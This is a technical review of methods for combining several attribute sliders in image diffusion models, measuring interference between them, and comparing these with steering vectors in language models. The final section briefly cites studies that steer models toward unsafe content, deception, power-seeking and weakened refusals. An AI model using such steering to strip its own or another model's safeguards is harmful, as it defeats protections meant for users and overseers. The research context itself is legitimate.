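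Another problem is that four of the five attributes are emotions. In a copy of DeepFace's code on Hugging Face, a single network scores seven expressions at once, including happy, sad, angry and surprised. Networks of this kind usually end with a step that makes the scores sum to one. If DeepFace's does, a higher score for "happy" must lower at least one other score, even when the slider works perfectly. Real expressions also exclude each other to some extent, since a sad face that starts to smile looks less sad.

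This link between the scores affects every method and should penalise sliders with a wide scope the most, so it probably doesn't explain CompSlider's lead. But some of the remaining 14 percent may come from the scoring rather than the sliders. Separate figures for age and the emotions would have helped, because a person of any age can smile.

The methods also ran on different image models. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and compare each method's images only with other images from the same method. That removes differences in style, but it cannot correct for a base model that links age and smiling more strongly than the others do. They also found that starting sampling from a noisy copy of an earlier result keeps details more consistent across slider values. If they used this technique in the test, it may have helped CompSlider independently of the training losses. The comparison between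 losses is stronger evidence because all three versions use the same base model.

The most important limitation for combining sliders is that the entanglement test moves only one slider at a time. It can detect an age slider that changes the smile, but not a failure that appears only when age, smile and surprise are all far from their usual values. The evidence for moving several sliders together consists of example images. The researchers could have set all five sliders to random values and checked whether DeepFace's score for each attribute still followed that attribute's slider.

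### The order of age and smile

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with separate sliders by applying two Concept Sliders in different orders. With the same smile setting, applying the smile slider before the age slider gave a young person with a closed smile, but applying the age slider first gave an open smile.

As with CharGen's stacks, the order of merging cannot explain this difference. Zhu and colleagues probably applied the sliders in separate runs or at different sampling steps, so the second slider worked on a picture the first had already changed. This would fit their statement that earlier methods need N passes through the network to control N attributes, since merged adapters do not. The example therefore shows a drawback of applying Concept Sliders one after another, but not necessarily of stacking them. CompSlider avoids the issue because it receives all the slider values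 at once.

### SliderSpace: a set of distinct directions

CompSlider starts from a list of attributes. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, instead let the image model determine the list. The user supplies one prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and the program does the following:

1. It generates about 5,000 images from the prompt and computes their CLIP embeddings, using the model's estimate of the finished picture at each denoising step.
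2. It applies principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … along which the embeddings vary most.
3. It trains one rank-one LoRA adapter for each direction, so that switching on adapter i moves the image's embedding along vᵢ.

If Δφᵢ is the change in the embedding that adapter i causes, the training loss is

Σᵢ [1 − cos(Δφᵢ, vᵢ)]

Because the target directions are perpendicular, two well-trained sliders should change the embedding in different ways. When Gandikota and colleagues left out this objective, many of the sliders were redundant or useless. Training 64 sliders takes less than two hours on one A100 data-centre graphics processor.

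SliderSpace trains its sliders to be distinct, but its loss has no term for two sliders acting together, so they are not trained in combination. Distinct sliders also may not match the attributes a user has in mind. If the model usually gives old people grey hair, for example, one slider may change both age and hair colour, and a user could not adjust them separately with it. Gandikota and colleagues used a language model to name the directions from their effects, and they note that the names are not always accurate.

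SliderSpace tests combinations by generating 2,500 images for each concept, each with three randomly chosen sliders out of 32 switched on. The images varied more than those of the base model, SDXL-DMD, and matched the prompt about as well. SDXL-DMD is a fast, four-step version of Stable Diffusion XL. In a user study, people chose the SliderSpace images as more diverse in 72.4 percent of comparisons with the base model.

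A larger experiment applied 64 general-purpose sliders to the fast model, using the captions of COCO-30k, a standard set of photographs. The sliders improved the model's Fréchet Inception Distance from 15.52 to 12.12, close to the 11.72 of ordinary Stable Diffusion XL, and raised its CLIP score slightly, from 28.92 to 29.13.

Random triples are a better test of image quality than a few chosen examples because they cover many of the 4,960 possible triples of 32 sliders. If combining three sliders often ruined the picture, FID and the match to the prompt would probably have become worse, though the gain in variety could hide some of the damage in FID. None of the measures shows whether all three changes appeared or whether one slider altered another's effect.

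In SliderSpace's test on artistic styles, a set of ten directions matched the FID of 64 Concept Sliders, and adding more directions helped up to about 40. Each image used only three directions from the set, so the test does not show that 40 sliders work together in one image.

### SliderEdit: one adapter for any instruction

*SliderEdit* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) attaches sliders to written instructions, so it is not limited to a fixed list of attributes. It uses FLUX-Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit, which edit a picture according to a request such as "make her laugh and make her hair curly". These models normally apply both changes at a fixed strength. SliderEdit gives each instruction its own slider, and a new attribute needs no further training.

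It does this with a single LoRA adapter that learns to cancel instructions. Suppose a request P contains several instructions and the program wants to remove instruction i. The frozen model makes a prediction for the request with that instruction deleted, and the adapter trains to produce the same prediction from the full request:

‖ε_adapted(x, P) − ε(x, P without i)‖²

(These models predict a velocity from noise towards the image, which plays the same part here as the noise prediction.) The adapter acts only on the tokens of the chosen instruction. If z is a token's vector at some layer, then

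z′ = (W + αᵢBA)z for the tokens of instruction i

z′ = Wz for all other tokens

The edit should disappear at αᵢ = 1 and has its normal strength at αᵢ = 0. Values in between weaken the edit, and negative values exaggerate it. With two instructions, the user sets α₁ and α₂ separately, but both instructions use the same matrices A and B.

For most of their experiments, Zarei and colleagues simplified the training by treating every request as a single instruction. The adapter still worked on requests with several instructions. In their example images, training it to remove one instruction from a longer request gave more independent control.

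The experiments tested one, two and three instructions on faces. With seven strengths per slider, three instructions give 343 images for each request. The paper's disentanglement scores, listed below, average several measures of the distance between the edited and original images. Lower is meant to be better.

| Instructions | FLUX-Kontext | Qwen-Image-Edit |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1912 | 0.2187 |
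| Two | 0.2509 | 0.3088 |
| Three | 0.2762 | 0.3630 |

Adobe Research (2026) describes SliderEdit as keeping control disentangled across two and three edits. The scores cannot confirm this because they measure distances that include the requested changes, so they should rise with each added instruction. Measuring bleed would require moving the slider for one instruction and checking whether the other requested attributes stayed the same.

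Some bleed comes from the editing model itself. Zarei and colleagues found that changing a person's skin tone could also change the hair colour or lighting, even without a slider. SliderEdit takes its training targets from the editing model, so an adapter that learns them perfectly will reproduce the same side effects, even with joint training.

### Why SliderEdit's sliders leak

The same group addressed interference between sliders in a later method. *SliderEdit++* (Zarei, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why changing one instruction can affect another.

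One reason is that attention mixes the tokens. The slider for "make her laugh" directly changes only the vectors for those words, but in the next attention layer the vectors for "make her hair curly" take in information from them. This changes the hair instruction even though its own slider hasn't moved. The other reason is that all the instructions share one adapter. It has no separate weights for hair and laughter, so cancelling one instruction may shift the output in partly the same direction as cancelling the other.

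SliderEdit++ adds a penalty for this overlap. During training, the program picks two instructions, a and b, and measures how the model's prediction changes when it cancels each one:

δ_a = ε(a cancelled) − ε(nothing cancelled)

δ_b = ε(b cancelled) − ε(nothing cancelled)

The penalty is the absolute cosine between the two changes:

|δ_a · δ_b| / (‖δ_a‖ ‖δ_b‖)

The penalty is zero when the changes are perpendicular and 1 when they point in the same or opposite directions. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, making adapters perpendicular within individual layers brought little or no benefit. SliderEdit++ instead compares the model's final predictions, so the penalty accounts for all interactions between layers within one sampling step.

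The penalty still leaves out one form of interference. Suppose that the prediction with two sliders is

ε₀ + α₁δ₁ + α₂δ₂ + α₁α₂w

where w is an extra change that appears only when both sliders are active. The program measures δ₁ with α₂ = 0 and δ₂ with α₁ = 0, so w never enters the penalty. Other parts of the training help with this, because the program also learns to cancel several instructions together. That covers the case in which both sliders are at 1, but not a case such as α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.7.

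The penalty can also conflict with SliderEdit's original objective. If the adapter cancelled each instruction exactly as the frozen model would, the frozen model would determine δ_a and δ_b. The adapter can therefore make them more perpendicular, and so lower the penalty, only by departing from the frozen model's targets. This may help by removing an unwanted change in hair colour, but it may also weaken a natural connection, such as make-up covering wrinkles.

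### What the rise to 0.8811 measures

Zarei and colleagues also introduced SlideBench, a benchmark of 285 edits in categories such as lighting, camera, character and style. Two vision-language models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, compare pictures from neighbouring slider positions and judge which shows the edit more strongly. The *monotonic progression* score is the share of correctly ordered pairs. A second score, *frame uniformity*, is high when each step of the slider changes the picture by a similar amount and the final edit is strong.

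With several sliders, the overall score rose from 0.7097 for SliderEdit to 0.8811 for SliderEdit++. This score probably does not measure interference between sliders, so the increase may not mean that interference fell. In the single-slider test, the overall score is the average of monotonic progression and frame uniformity, and the same calculation fits the results for several sliders. Monotonic progression, averaged over the two judges, rose from 0.66 to 0.79. Frame uniformity, measured with the image networks SigLIP and DINOv2, rose from about 0.77 to 0.98. Averaging the two measures gives 0.72 for SliderEdit and 0.88 for SliderEdit++, very close to the reported scores.

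Zarei and colleagues measure disentanglement separately. They move one slider, keep the others fixed and score every picture against captions for the other attributes. If the scores are s₁ to s_A and their mean is s̄, the result is the mean absolute deviation:

D = (1/A) Σ |s − s̄|

This measure suits combinations better than CompSlider's published test because the program repeats the measurement with the other sliders fixed at different settings. Zarei and colleagues report that SliderEdit++ improved on SliderEdit on this measure too, but they warn that it is not fully reliable because the networks behind the scores often miss small changes.

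A smoother slider can also get a better D score without causing less bleed. Suppose that moving the age slider through eight positions raises the smile score from 0 to 1. The total bleed is the same whether the change happens in one jump halfway or in equal steps, but D is 0.5 for the jump and 0.29 for the equal steps.

SliderEdit++ also adds three terms that make sliders smoother. Two of them train the output at a middle setting to be the average of the outputs on either side; one applies to the model's prediction and the other to the features of the estimated picture. The third limits how strongly the adapter can stretch any vector. On single sliders with the same base model, the three terms together raised the overall score from 0.7209 to 0.8116. The cosine penalty could not have contributed to this gain, because it needs two instructions.

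Zarei and colleagues tested the cosine penalty only together with the smoothness terms, so their comparison with several sliders cannot show how much each contributed. A version with only the smoothness terms would have separated their effects.

The number of sliders combined in the test is not reported. SliderEdit++ scored higher with several sliders than with one (0.8811 against 0.8116), so the edits in the two tests probably differed in difficulty. The scores therefore do not show how quickly performance falls as a user adds sliders. The example images show less interference than SliderEdit's, with one edit staying nearly constant while another changes, for instance, but they do not show how often this happens.

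### The cost of joint training

CompSlider has less bleed, but its set of attributes is fixed. Adding a seventeenth slider would require a classifier for the new attribute and probably retraining. The original training took 16 hours on eight A100 processors, or 128 processor-hours. Ezra and colleagues measured 22 minutes of training for one Concept Slider, so training sixteen separately would take about six hours, although the hardware may differ. Joint training makes more sense for a product with a stable set of controls, such as a portrait editor, than for a user who wants a new slider every day.

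CompSlider also needs an image model that accepts CLIP image embeddings. Because one embedding describes the whole picture, CompSlider changes everyone in a group at once. The method by Baumann and colleagues gives more control over group pictures because it can add a vector to the noun for one person.

SliderSpace takes much less compute per slider, but each set of sliders is made for one prompt. Some sets also work on other subjects, as when sliders trained on "person" worked on police officers, athletes and even dogs. The user still has to look through the sliders and may not find the attribute they want.

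SliderEdit and SliderEdit++ need no training for a new attribute because the user can write any instruction, but they depend heavily on the editing model. Zarei and colleagues found that camera changes were difficult for every method they tested, and they attribute this partly to the underlying model.

Separate adapters could also gain some of the benefit of random combinations. When training a new slider, one could freeze the existing ones, switch on a random few of them at each step, and train the new one to leave their attributes unchanged. Adding a slider would then not require retraining the whole set. None of these papers tests this approach, but it is worth trying because random combinations produced most of CompSlider's reduction in bleed.

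## How many directions combine, and what fails first

Published combinations range from two to fifty directions. They are hard to compare because the teams applied the directions at different strengths and looked for different failures.

*Beyond Sliders* (2025) stacks sliders for "chubby", age and smiling, and shows the result in example images. *Att-Adapter* (2025) trains one model that takes 20 attributes along with the prompt. *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores edits of one attribute and of two, which few other teams have done.

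| Study | Method and where it acts | Most combined | Judged by | First failure reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Composable Diffusion, noise predictions | 3 | Classifier | Faces with every attribute fell from 99% to 69% |
| *SEGA* | Masked noise predictions | 4 | Raters | Hat succeeded on 89% of faces, against 99% alone |
| Brack and colleagues | LEDITS++, masked noise predictions | 3 | CLIP score, LPIPS | None for sets of three |
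| Ezra and colleagues | FreeSliders, noise predictions | 3 | Example images | None |
| Gandikota and colleagues | Concept Sliders, weights | 50 | Example images | None for the stack |
| Dihlmann and colleagues | CharGen, weights | 14 | Timing only | Age changed lip size; age with make-up blurred the image |
| Chen and colleagues | Measured Sliders, weights | 3 | Measured image properties | All properties moved the right way in 86% of tests with three, 97% with two |
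| Zhong and colleagues | Merged content adapters, weights | 5 | Vision-language model | Lost detail, deformed fingers |
| Gandikota and colleagues | SliderSpace, weights | 3 of 32 | Variety, match to prompt | None |
| Zarei and colleagues | SliderEdit, weights | 3 | Distance from the original | Skin tone changed hair colour |
| Sridhar and Vasconcelos | Prompt Sliders, text embedding | 6 | Example images | Strong curly hair changed the pose |
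| Baumann and colleagues | Noun vectors, text embedding | 2 per person | Example images | Make-up reduced wrinkles |
| Ye and colleagues | All-in-One Slider, text embedding | 2 | Vision-language model, face recognition | Identity score fell from 0.70 to 0.65 |
| Zhu and colleagues | CompSlider, image embedding | 16 inputs, one moved at a time | Attribute classifier | Another attribute changed in 14% of cases |

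"None" in the table usually means that nobody measured the failure. The table still suggests that sliders lose separate control over attributes before the images lose coherence. Attributes already affect each other in combinations of two to four, while images made with fifty sliders still look coherent. Merged content adapters lose both separate control and coherence at about the same time, by the time five are combined.

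### One attribute against two

Ye and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a text embedding as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They trained it on 52,000 texts covering 52 facial attributes. To add an attribute, they look up the dictionary entries for its name, multiply them by a strength λ, and add the resulting vector to the prompt's embedding.

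They tested "old", "smile" and "makeup" alone and in all three pairs, and ran Concept Sliders and Baumann and colleagues' method on the same edits. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, graded whether the edit appeared, whether the person was still recognisable and whether the image looked natural. A face-recognition network separately scored identity. Each attribute appears in two of the three pairs, so the averages for one and two attributes cover the same edits:

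| Method | Grade, one | Grade, two | Identity, one | Identity, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Sliders | 4.16 | 4.00 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Baumann and colleagues | 4.23 | 3.99 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| All-in-One Slider | 4.20 | 4.31 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

All three methods preserved identity less well with the second attribute. The grades are less informative because they combine edit success and preservation in one score, and All-in-One's grade rose when the task became harder. Ye and colleagues ran every method at its default settings, so the edits may have differed in strength.

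Some pairs gave unexpected results. With Concept Sliders, adding make-up to "old" raised the identity score from 0.43 to 0.52. The make-up may have hidden some of the ageing, as it did in Baumann and colleagues' examples. If so, the higher score is a sign of interference.

### How interference grows in a linear model

The earlier sketch with straight directions extends to any number of sliders. Let u₁ to u_N be directions of length 1, and set every slider to 1. The total change is S = u₁ + … + u_N, and its squared length is the sum of all the products uᵢ · uⱼ. N of these products pair a direction with itself and equal 1. The other N(N − 1) are cosines between different directions. If their mean is c, then

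‖S‖² = N + N(N − 1)c

The level of attribute i is the projection of S onto its direction:

uᵢ · S = 1 + Σ uᵢ · uⱼ (over all j other than i)

The 1 is the slider's own push, and the sum is bleed from the others. If every cosine equals c, the bleed is (N − 1)c. If the cosines have size c but random signs, they mostly cancel. The typical bleed is then c√(N − 1), and the typical length of S is √N, the same as with no overlap. For overlaps of size 0.1, the results are:

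| Sliders | Length, random signs | Length, same sign | Bleed, random signs | Bleed, same sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 7.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 17.2 | 0.7 | 4.9 |

If the overlaps all have the same sign, bleed equals the slider's own push at N = 1 + 1/c, which is 11 sliders here. If the signs are random, this takes 101 sliders. A test with two or three sliders therefore can't distinguish a set that will combine well from one that won't.

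The signs of the cosines depend partly on the user, because turning a slider down reverses its direction. A user who moves some sliders up and others down at random gets the milder case even if all the cosines are positive with every slider turned up. The cosines can't all be strongly negative, because the squared length of the directions' sum can't be below zero. For fifty directions, the mean pairwise cosine is at least −1/49, or about −0.02.

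It is unclear which case is more realistic for image sliders. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) found that successive edits to the weights of vision-language models were mostly positively correlated. The later edits kept changing the same small set of coordinates and were strongly aligned with each other. This shows that changes to a network can add up in one direction instead of cancelling, although these edits were not sliders.

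### Where real networks depart from the model

A slider's effect may not be proportional to its setting. Zarei and colleagues describe their editing model's output as highly nonlinear in the adapter's scale. With longer training, the original SliderEdit adapter tended to switch the edit on abruptly instead of strengthening it gradually, so they had to stop training early. When sliders are combined, another slider might trigger this abrupt change even if the adapter's own setting stays the same.

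Attributes also have limits. A face can't smile 4.9 times as much as normal, so a push that large would have to produce something else, such as a distorted mouth. Cosines describe only pairs of directions, but three sliders together can have effects that no two of them have. Fifty sliders form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples.

Some departures from the linear model may help the user. The sampler moves the picture towards more probable images at every step, which could repair small errors. Ye and colleagues' identity scores fell more slowly than a linear model would predict. If the score is a cosine similarity, the loss of identity (1 minus the score) grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. The loss from two perpendicular edits should then equal the sum of their separate losses, so the average loss should double from one attribute to two. It rose by 6 percent for Concept Sliders,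 16 percent for All-in-One and 34 percent for Baumann and colleagues' method. The second edit may have weakened the first, or much of the loss may come from making any edit at all.

### Why fifty and five can both be right

Suppose, for illustration, that an image breaks once the total change is longer than 5. The model can then combine 100 perpendicular sliders at strength 0.5, 25 at strength 1, or 6 at strength 2. If the mean cosine between sliders is 0.1, these limits fall to 27, 11 and 4. So the same model could handle fifty perpendicular sliders at strength 0.5 but fail with five overlapping ones at strength 2.

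Slider settings can't be used to tell which case applies, because methods use different scales. Chiu and colleagues ran their sliders from 0 to 0.4, while CharGen's settings go from −10 to 10. Even for one method, the size of the edits varies between tests. Concept Sliders had an LPIPS of 0.06 for age in Gandikota and colleagues' test and 0.16 for age and emotions in Zhu and colleagues' test, which used different prompts.

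One strong direction can also use up most of the available length. The sum of ten perpendicular directions of length 1 has length 3.2, but this rises to 5.8 if one of them has length 5. Foteinopoulou and colleagues warn that treating all adapters alike can favour those with stronger activations, because public adapters differ in their training and in the scale at which they work best.

Content adapters also make larger and more complicated changes than most sliders, because they have to reproduce a particular character or garment, while an age slider adjusts something the model can already draw. The 17 Stable Diffusion XL adapters that Sathiyalogeswaran and colleagues studied have an average rank of about 105, compared with 4 for a Concept Slider.

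The judging also differed. Zhong and colleagues' judge took off points for each missing element, whereas a viewer of the fifty-slider images would hardly notice if the twentieth attribute had faded.

### Causes and remedies

The reported failures have five main causes, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Cause | How to recognise it | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated training data | The side effect appears with one slider, and also when words replace the slider | Preservation prompts, or training on random combinations | The prompts protect only what they name; joint training usually fixes the list of attributes |
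| Overlapping directions | Single-slider tests predict the side effect, which reverses when the slider does | Solve for all levels together, or penalise overlap in training | The user must measure every pair; a penalty may also weaken natural links |
| Total size of the change | Damage appears with many different mixes and fades when all strengths fall | Lower or average the strengths | Every edit becomes weaker |
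| Shared attention or image regions | The problem fades when the edits target separate subjects | Masks, or vectors on separate nouns | Masks often need extra computation or user input; neither remedy separates edits to one face well |
| Timing | The result depends on the order of edits or on when the sliders switch on | Apply all sliders together, after the layout has formed | A late start weakens the edits and gives up control of the layout |

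The causes can occur together. For example, correlated photographs are one reason directions overlap. A simple first step is to halve every strength. In the linear model, this halves the total change but leaves the ratio of bleed to intended change the same. If the picture recovers but the attributes still affect each other in the same proportion, the total size of the change was only part of the problem.

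Zarei and colleagues offer another way to fix side effects outside the target area. The user marks a region, and in the last two denoising steps the program replaces everything outside it with a noisy copy of the original picture. Like other masks, this doesn't prevent side effects inside the region.

FreeSliders can combine several attributes by joining their prompts into one. Ezra and colleagues did this for "smile", "glasses" and "lipstick". Each step then needs no more network runs than it would for a single slider, but the three attributes share one strength setting.

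Sometimes a single faulty adapter causes the failure. Foteinopoulou and colleagues corrupted two adapters and compared them with five clean ones. Both corrupted adapters stood out after one run of the network, so a program could remove such adapters before combining the rest.

The software around the sliders can also degrade images. CharGen's fast sampler loses fine detail even without many sliders combined. A single pass through it left a portrait at an LPIPS distance of 0.18 from the original. Some of the blur in CharGen's images may therefore come from the sampler rather than from interference.

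### The experiment that is missing

No study published by early October 2026 appears to have measured both bleed and image quality while increasing the number of true sliders at a fixed strength. Chen and colleagues came closest by testing pairs and triples, but only of simple properties of the whole image. Ye and colleagues stopped at two attributes and did not match strengths.

The test suggested earlier for Concept Sliders, with random sets of up to fifty, would fill this gap. All the sliders should affect portraits, so that each one contributes to the result. The researchers would first set each slider to produce half of its usable range on its own. Ezra and colleagues' procedure needs 390 images per slider, so calibrating all fifty would take 19,500 images.

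They would then put the sliders in 20 random orders and apply the first 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 from each order. With 50 prompts and fixed starting noise, that makes 6,000 images, plus the originals. They would repeat this under three conditions:

- *Reinforcing:* every slider at its calibrated strength, turned up or down so that the known side effects mostly add.
- *Random:* the same strengths, with each slider turned up or down at random.
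- *Scaled:* the random settings divided by √N, which would keep the total change about constant if the directions were perpendicular.

Comparing the reinforcing and random conditions would show how much the signs of the overlaps matter. If the damage in the random condition disappeared in the scaled condition, the total size of the change would be the likely cause, but if it remained, the number of sliders would matter for some other reason.

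For each image, the researchers would compare the level of every requested attribute with its level when its slider was used alone. They would also track identity and about ten attributes that no slider targets, because a stack of fifty sliders leaves few other attributes in which to detect unintended changes. Human raters who don't know how many sliders were used would judge damage and check a sample of the automatic labels. With 200 rated images for each stack size and condition, the standard error of a damage rate would be at most about 3.5 percentage points if the images were independent. Images that share a prompt or slider order are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty would be somewhat larger.

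## Which lessons carry over to steering vectors in language models

Developers can steer a language model by adding a vector to its internal activations, but when they add several, the vectors interfere with one another. Five lessons from image models might help: making edits sparse, limiting when they act, controlling their total size, making their directions perpendicular, and training them for use in combination. Experiments with two to five vectors support limiting when edits act and controlling their total size. They mostly contradict the lesson on perpendicular directions, and they do not isolate the effect of sparse edits or of training for combinations.

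### Computing a steering vector

A steering vector is usually the average difference between a model's activations on two contrasting sets of texts. van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, computed one for short-sightedness from 500 questions with two possible answers. In one question, the choice is between an 8 percent chance of winning $100 today and a 12 percent chance of winning $200 in a month.

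They ran Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, on each question twice, once followed by the short-sighted answer and once by the other. Each time, they recorded the *residual stream* at the last token. This is the list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. With h for these activations at a chosen layer, the vector is

v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(question i, short-sighted answer) − h(question i, other answer)]

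Both texts in a pair contain the same question, so its subject matter largely cancels, much as the shared content of a slider's opposing prompts does. To steer the model on a new question, the program replaces h at that layer with h + αv. A positive α makes short-sighted answers more likely, and a negative α makes them less likely. To combine two vectors, the program uses h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂.

### Matching image methods with language methods

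Each place where image methods add a direction has a counterpart in language models:

| Image method | Language method | What both change |
|---|---|---|
| Summed noise predictions | Arithmetic on next-token scores | The network's output, at the cost of extra runs |
| LoRA sliders | LoRA adapters and other weight edits | The weights, before the model runs |
| Text-embedding and h-space directions | Steering vectors | The vectors inside the network, during the run |

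A next-token score, or logit, is the number that a language model assigns to each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. Liu and colleagues' rule for images works on these too, with log probabilities in place of noise predictions:

log p̃(y) = log p(y | x) + Σᵢ sᵢ [log p(y | x, cᵢ) − log p(y | x)] + constant

Here x is the text so far, y is a candidate for the next token, and each cᵢ is an instruction such as "be formal". In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) compare their method to contrastive decoding, which also uses differences between predictions, but they use the differences only to set the strength of their steering vectors.

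Adding log probabilities has its own error, similar to that of summed noise predictions at intermediate noise levels. Suppose two instructions each give the openings A and B a probability of one half. After A, both instructions allow only the same single continuation. After B, one instruction gives two continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the probabilities of the complete texts and rescaling gives A about 85 percent, because the instructions agree after it. Combining the predictions one token at a time gives A only 50 percent, because it ignores what comes later.

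Directions in h-space are similar to steering vectors, but not equivalent. An h-space direction doesn't change information that bypasses the middle of the U-Net. A vector added to the residual stream reaches every later layer, so it is less likely to miss part of the output but more likely to have unintended effects.

### Where text differs from images

A diffusion model revises the whole picture at every step, so later steps can partly repair an early mistake. A language model normally keeps each token it has produced and bases the next one on it, so steering can keep affecting the reply after it is turned off. For example, once a reply has begun in Italian, the existing text makes the model more likely to continue in Italian.

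Text also lacks the spatial separation that makes some image edits easy to combine. Guidance can reduce the trees in one part of a street scene and the people in another, but a reply's language, tone and honesty all depend on the same words. A program could steer only certain tokens, but most attributes that developers want to combine apply to the whole reply, just as several attributes can apply to the same face.

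Some of the experiments avoid these differences by testing only one token. Van der Weij and colleagues asked the model to choose between two answers. Such a test shows whether one vector changes another's effect on a single prediction, but not whether a long reply stays coherent.

### From one vector to five

Van der Weij and colleagues tried to steer five behaviours at once: short-sightedness, wealth-seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration and political sycophancy. They first combined the five vectors into one and applied it at layer 15. They tried eight versions, summing or averaging the vectors, with or without scaling each by its best individual strength, and adding or subtracting the result.

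Only short-sightedness kept a substantial effect in the intended direction. None of the eight versions had much effect on wealth-seeking, and most changed attitudes to immigration in the wrong direction. In some cases, the model gave almost the same answer to every question.

Adding each vector at a different layer, from 11 to 15, worked better. Short-sightedness and wealth-seeking responded about as strongly as when steered alone, but agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded less reliably. Sycophancy hardly changed in either test, but its vector had also failed alone. At a shared strength of 1 or −1, the model's accuracy at predicting ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points.

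A vector added at layer 11 stays in the residual stream and passes through layer 15, so using separate layers does not isolate the vectors from each other. The improvement may come from adding each vector at the layer where the researchers measured it. It may also come from the choice of strength, because they tried 81 shared strengths for the separate layers but only a few fixed combinations for the single vector.

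Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, measured how steering weakens as the number of vectors grows. They used three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of five attributes. One contains conversational tones, such as casual and concise, and the other contains personality traits, such as humour and deception. They tested every single attribute, pair and triple, and a language model graded each requested attribute from 0 to 10. The average gains over the unsteered models were:

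| Attributes and method | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits, summed vectors | 1.22 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Traits, ORBIT | 2.09 | 1.91 | 1.73 |
| Tones, summed vectors | 2.22 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Tones, ORBIT | 2.51 | 1.12 | 0.48 |

The paper that introduces ORBIT, a method that rotates activations instead of adding to them, also tested summed vectors. It used the largest strength that kept the text coherent, so interference shows up as weak attributes, not as broken text. If coherence limited only the total length of the change, two perpendicular vectors would each keep 71 percent of the strength they have alone, and three would each keep 58 percent. The measured gains fell much further, to about 35 percent with two vectors and 20 percent with three.

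Part of this decline may come from the judge. The average grade of the unsteered replies rose from 3.9 with one tone to 5.2 with three, though it should have stayed the same because every tone appears equally often among the single tones, pairs and triples. The judge evidently graded more generously when asked about several tones, which may have left less room for steering to improve the grades.

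### Limiting when the edit acts: supported, with the timing reversed

Concept Sliders work best when they switch on after the picture's layout has formed, whereas strong steering in text is most useful at the start. Scalena and colleagues steered the open model Mistral 7B Instruct towards a language (Italian, French, Spanish or Chinese) and, at the same time, towards either informal style or unsafe content. They computed a separate vector for each position in the reply, using 30 pairs of prompts that each contained four worked examples.

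One study compared four schedules for steering a language model: steering only the first token, steering every token equally, reducing the strength steadily to zero, and adjusting the strength at every token. Steering only the first token often failed. In one case, the model began with *Due*, Italian for "two", and then continued in English with "to the arid climate". Steering every token at a strength of 4 produced Italian words that made no sense together.

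The adaptive schedule compares the model's next-token predictions with and without strong steering. It sets the strength to

αᵢ = min(KL(unsteered ‖ steered), 2)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The comparison covers only the most likely tokens. If the text so far already has the property, steering barely changes the prediction, so αᵢ falls close to zero. The program computes a separate αᵢ for each property.

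In most cases, this schedule gave the best trade-off between fluency and expressing both properties. The steering strength usually dropped sharply after the first few tokens. When steering the output language, it fell once the reply contained a few complete words in the requested language.

The timing differs because the early steps of an image fix its layout, which the user normally wants to keep, while the first words of a reply set its language and tone, which the developer wants to change. Later words tend to keep that language and tone without much further steering. This may not hold for conciseness, which depends on where the reply ends. The evidence also comes from only one model and covers two properties at a time.

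Steering can also be limited to certain layers. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, found that vectors for language worked best in early layers, while vectors for conciseness and for weakening refusals worked best in middle layers. In the deepest layer they tested, the language vectors had almost no effect on any of four models.

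### Controlling the total size: supported

Several experiments show that too much total change damages text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that even a single vector applied at high strength lowers writing quality. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a vector meant to produce analogies often made the model repeat the word "imagine" endlessly at strengths above 2.

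The same steering strength can produce very different amounts of change. Kang and colleagues scaled all their vectors to length 1, but still had to use strengths of 4 to 8 for the Llama models and 40 to 80 for the Qwen models. Ghasemi and colleagues left their vectors unscaled in one comparison and found that the longest trait vector in a layer could be 2.8 times as long as the shortest, so it can dominate when the vectors are simply added.

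In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by calibrating each vector. They looked for the range of strengths over which the trait rises steadily from near its lowest level to near its highest, then relabelled the ends as −1 and 1. For one power-seeking vector, the useful range was only −0.6 to 0.5 on the original scale.

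They then steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards less bias, less toxicity and more truthfulness. The table shows how often, in percent, the model preferred the desired answer on a standard test of each:

| Method | Bias | Toxicity | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.5 | 89.0 | 63.0 |
| Adding vectors, original strengths | 48.0 | 47.0 | 43.5 |
| Adding vectors, calibrated strengths | 59.0 | 81.0 | 54.0 |
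| Setting levels | 72.0 | 96.0 | 84.0 |
| Setting levels in new coordinates | 69.5 | 95.0 | 78.5 |

Calibration prevented much of the damage from adding the vectors, but the results were still no better than without steering. As with image sliders, a strength that suits one direction alone may be too high when several are combined.

Setting a level worked much better than adding a fixed amount. If u is a trait's direction, scaled to length 1, and t is the desired level, the program computes

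x′ = x + (t − u · x)u

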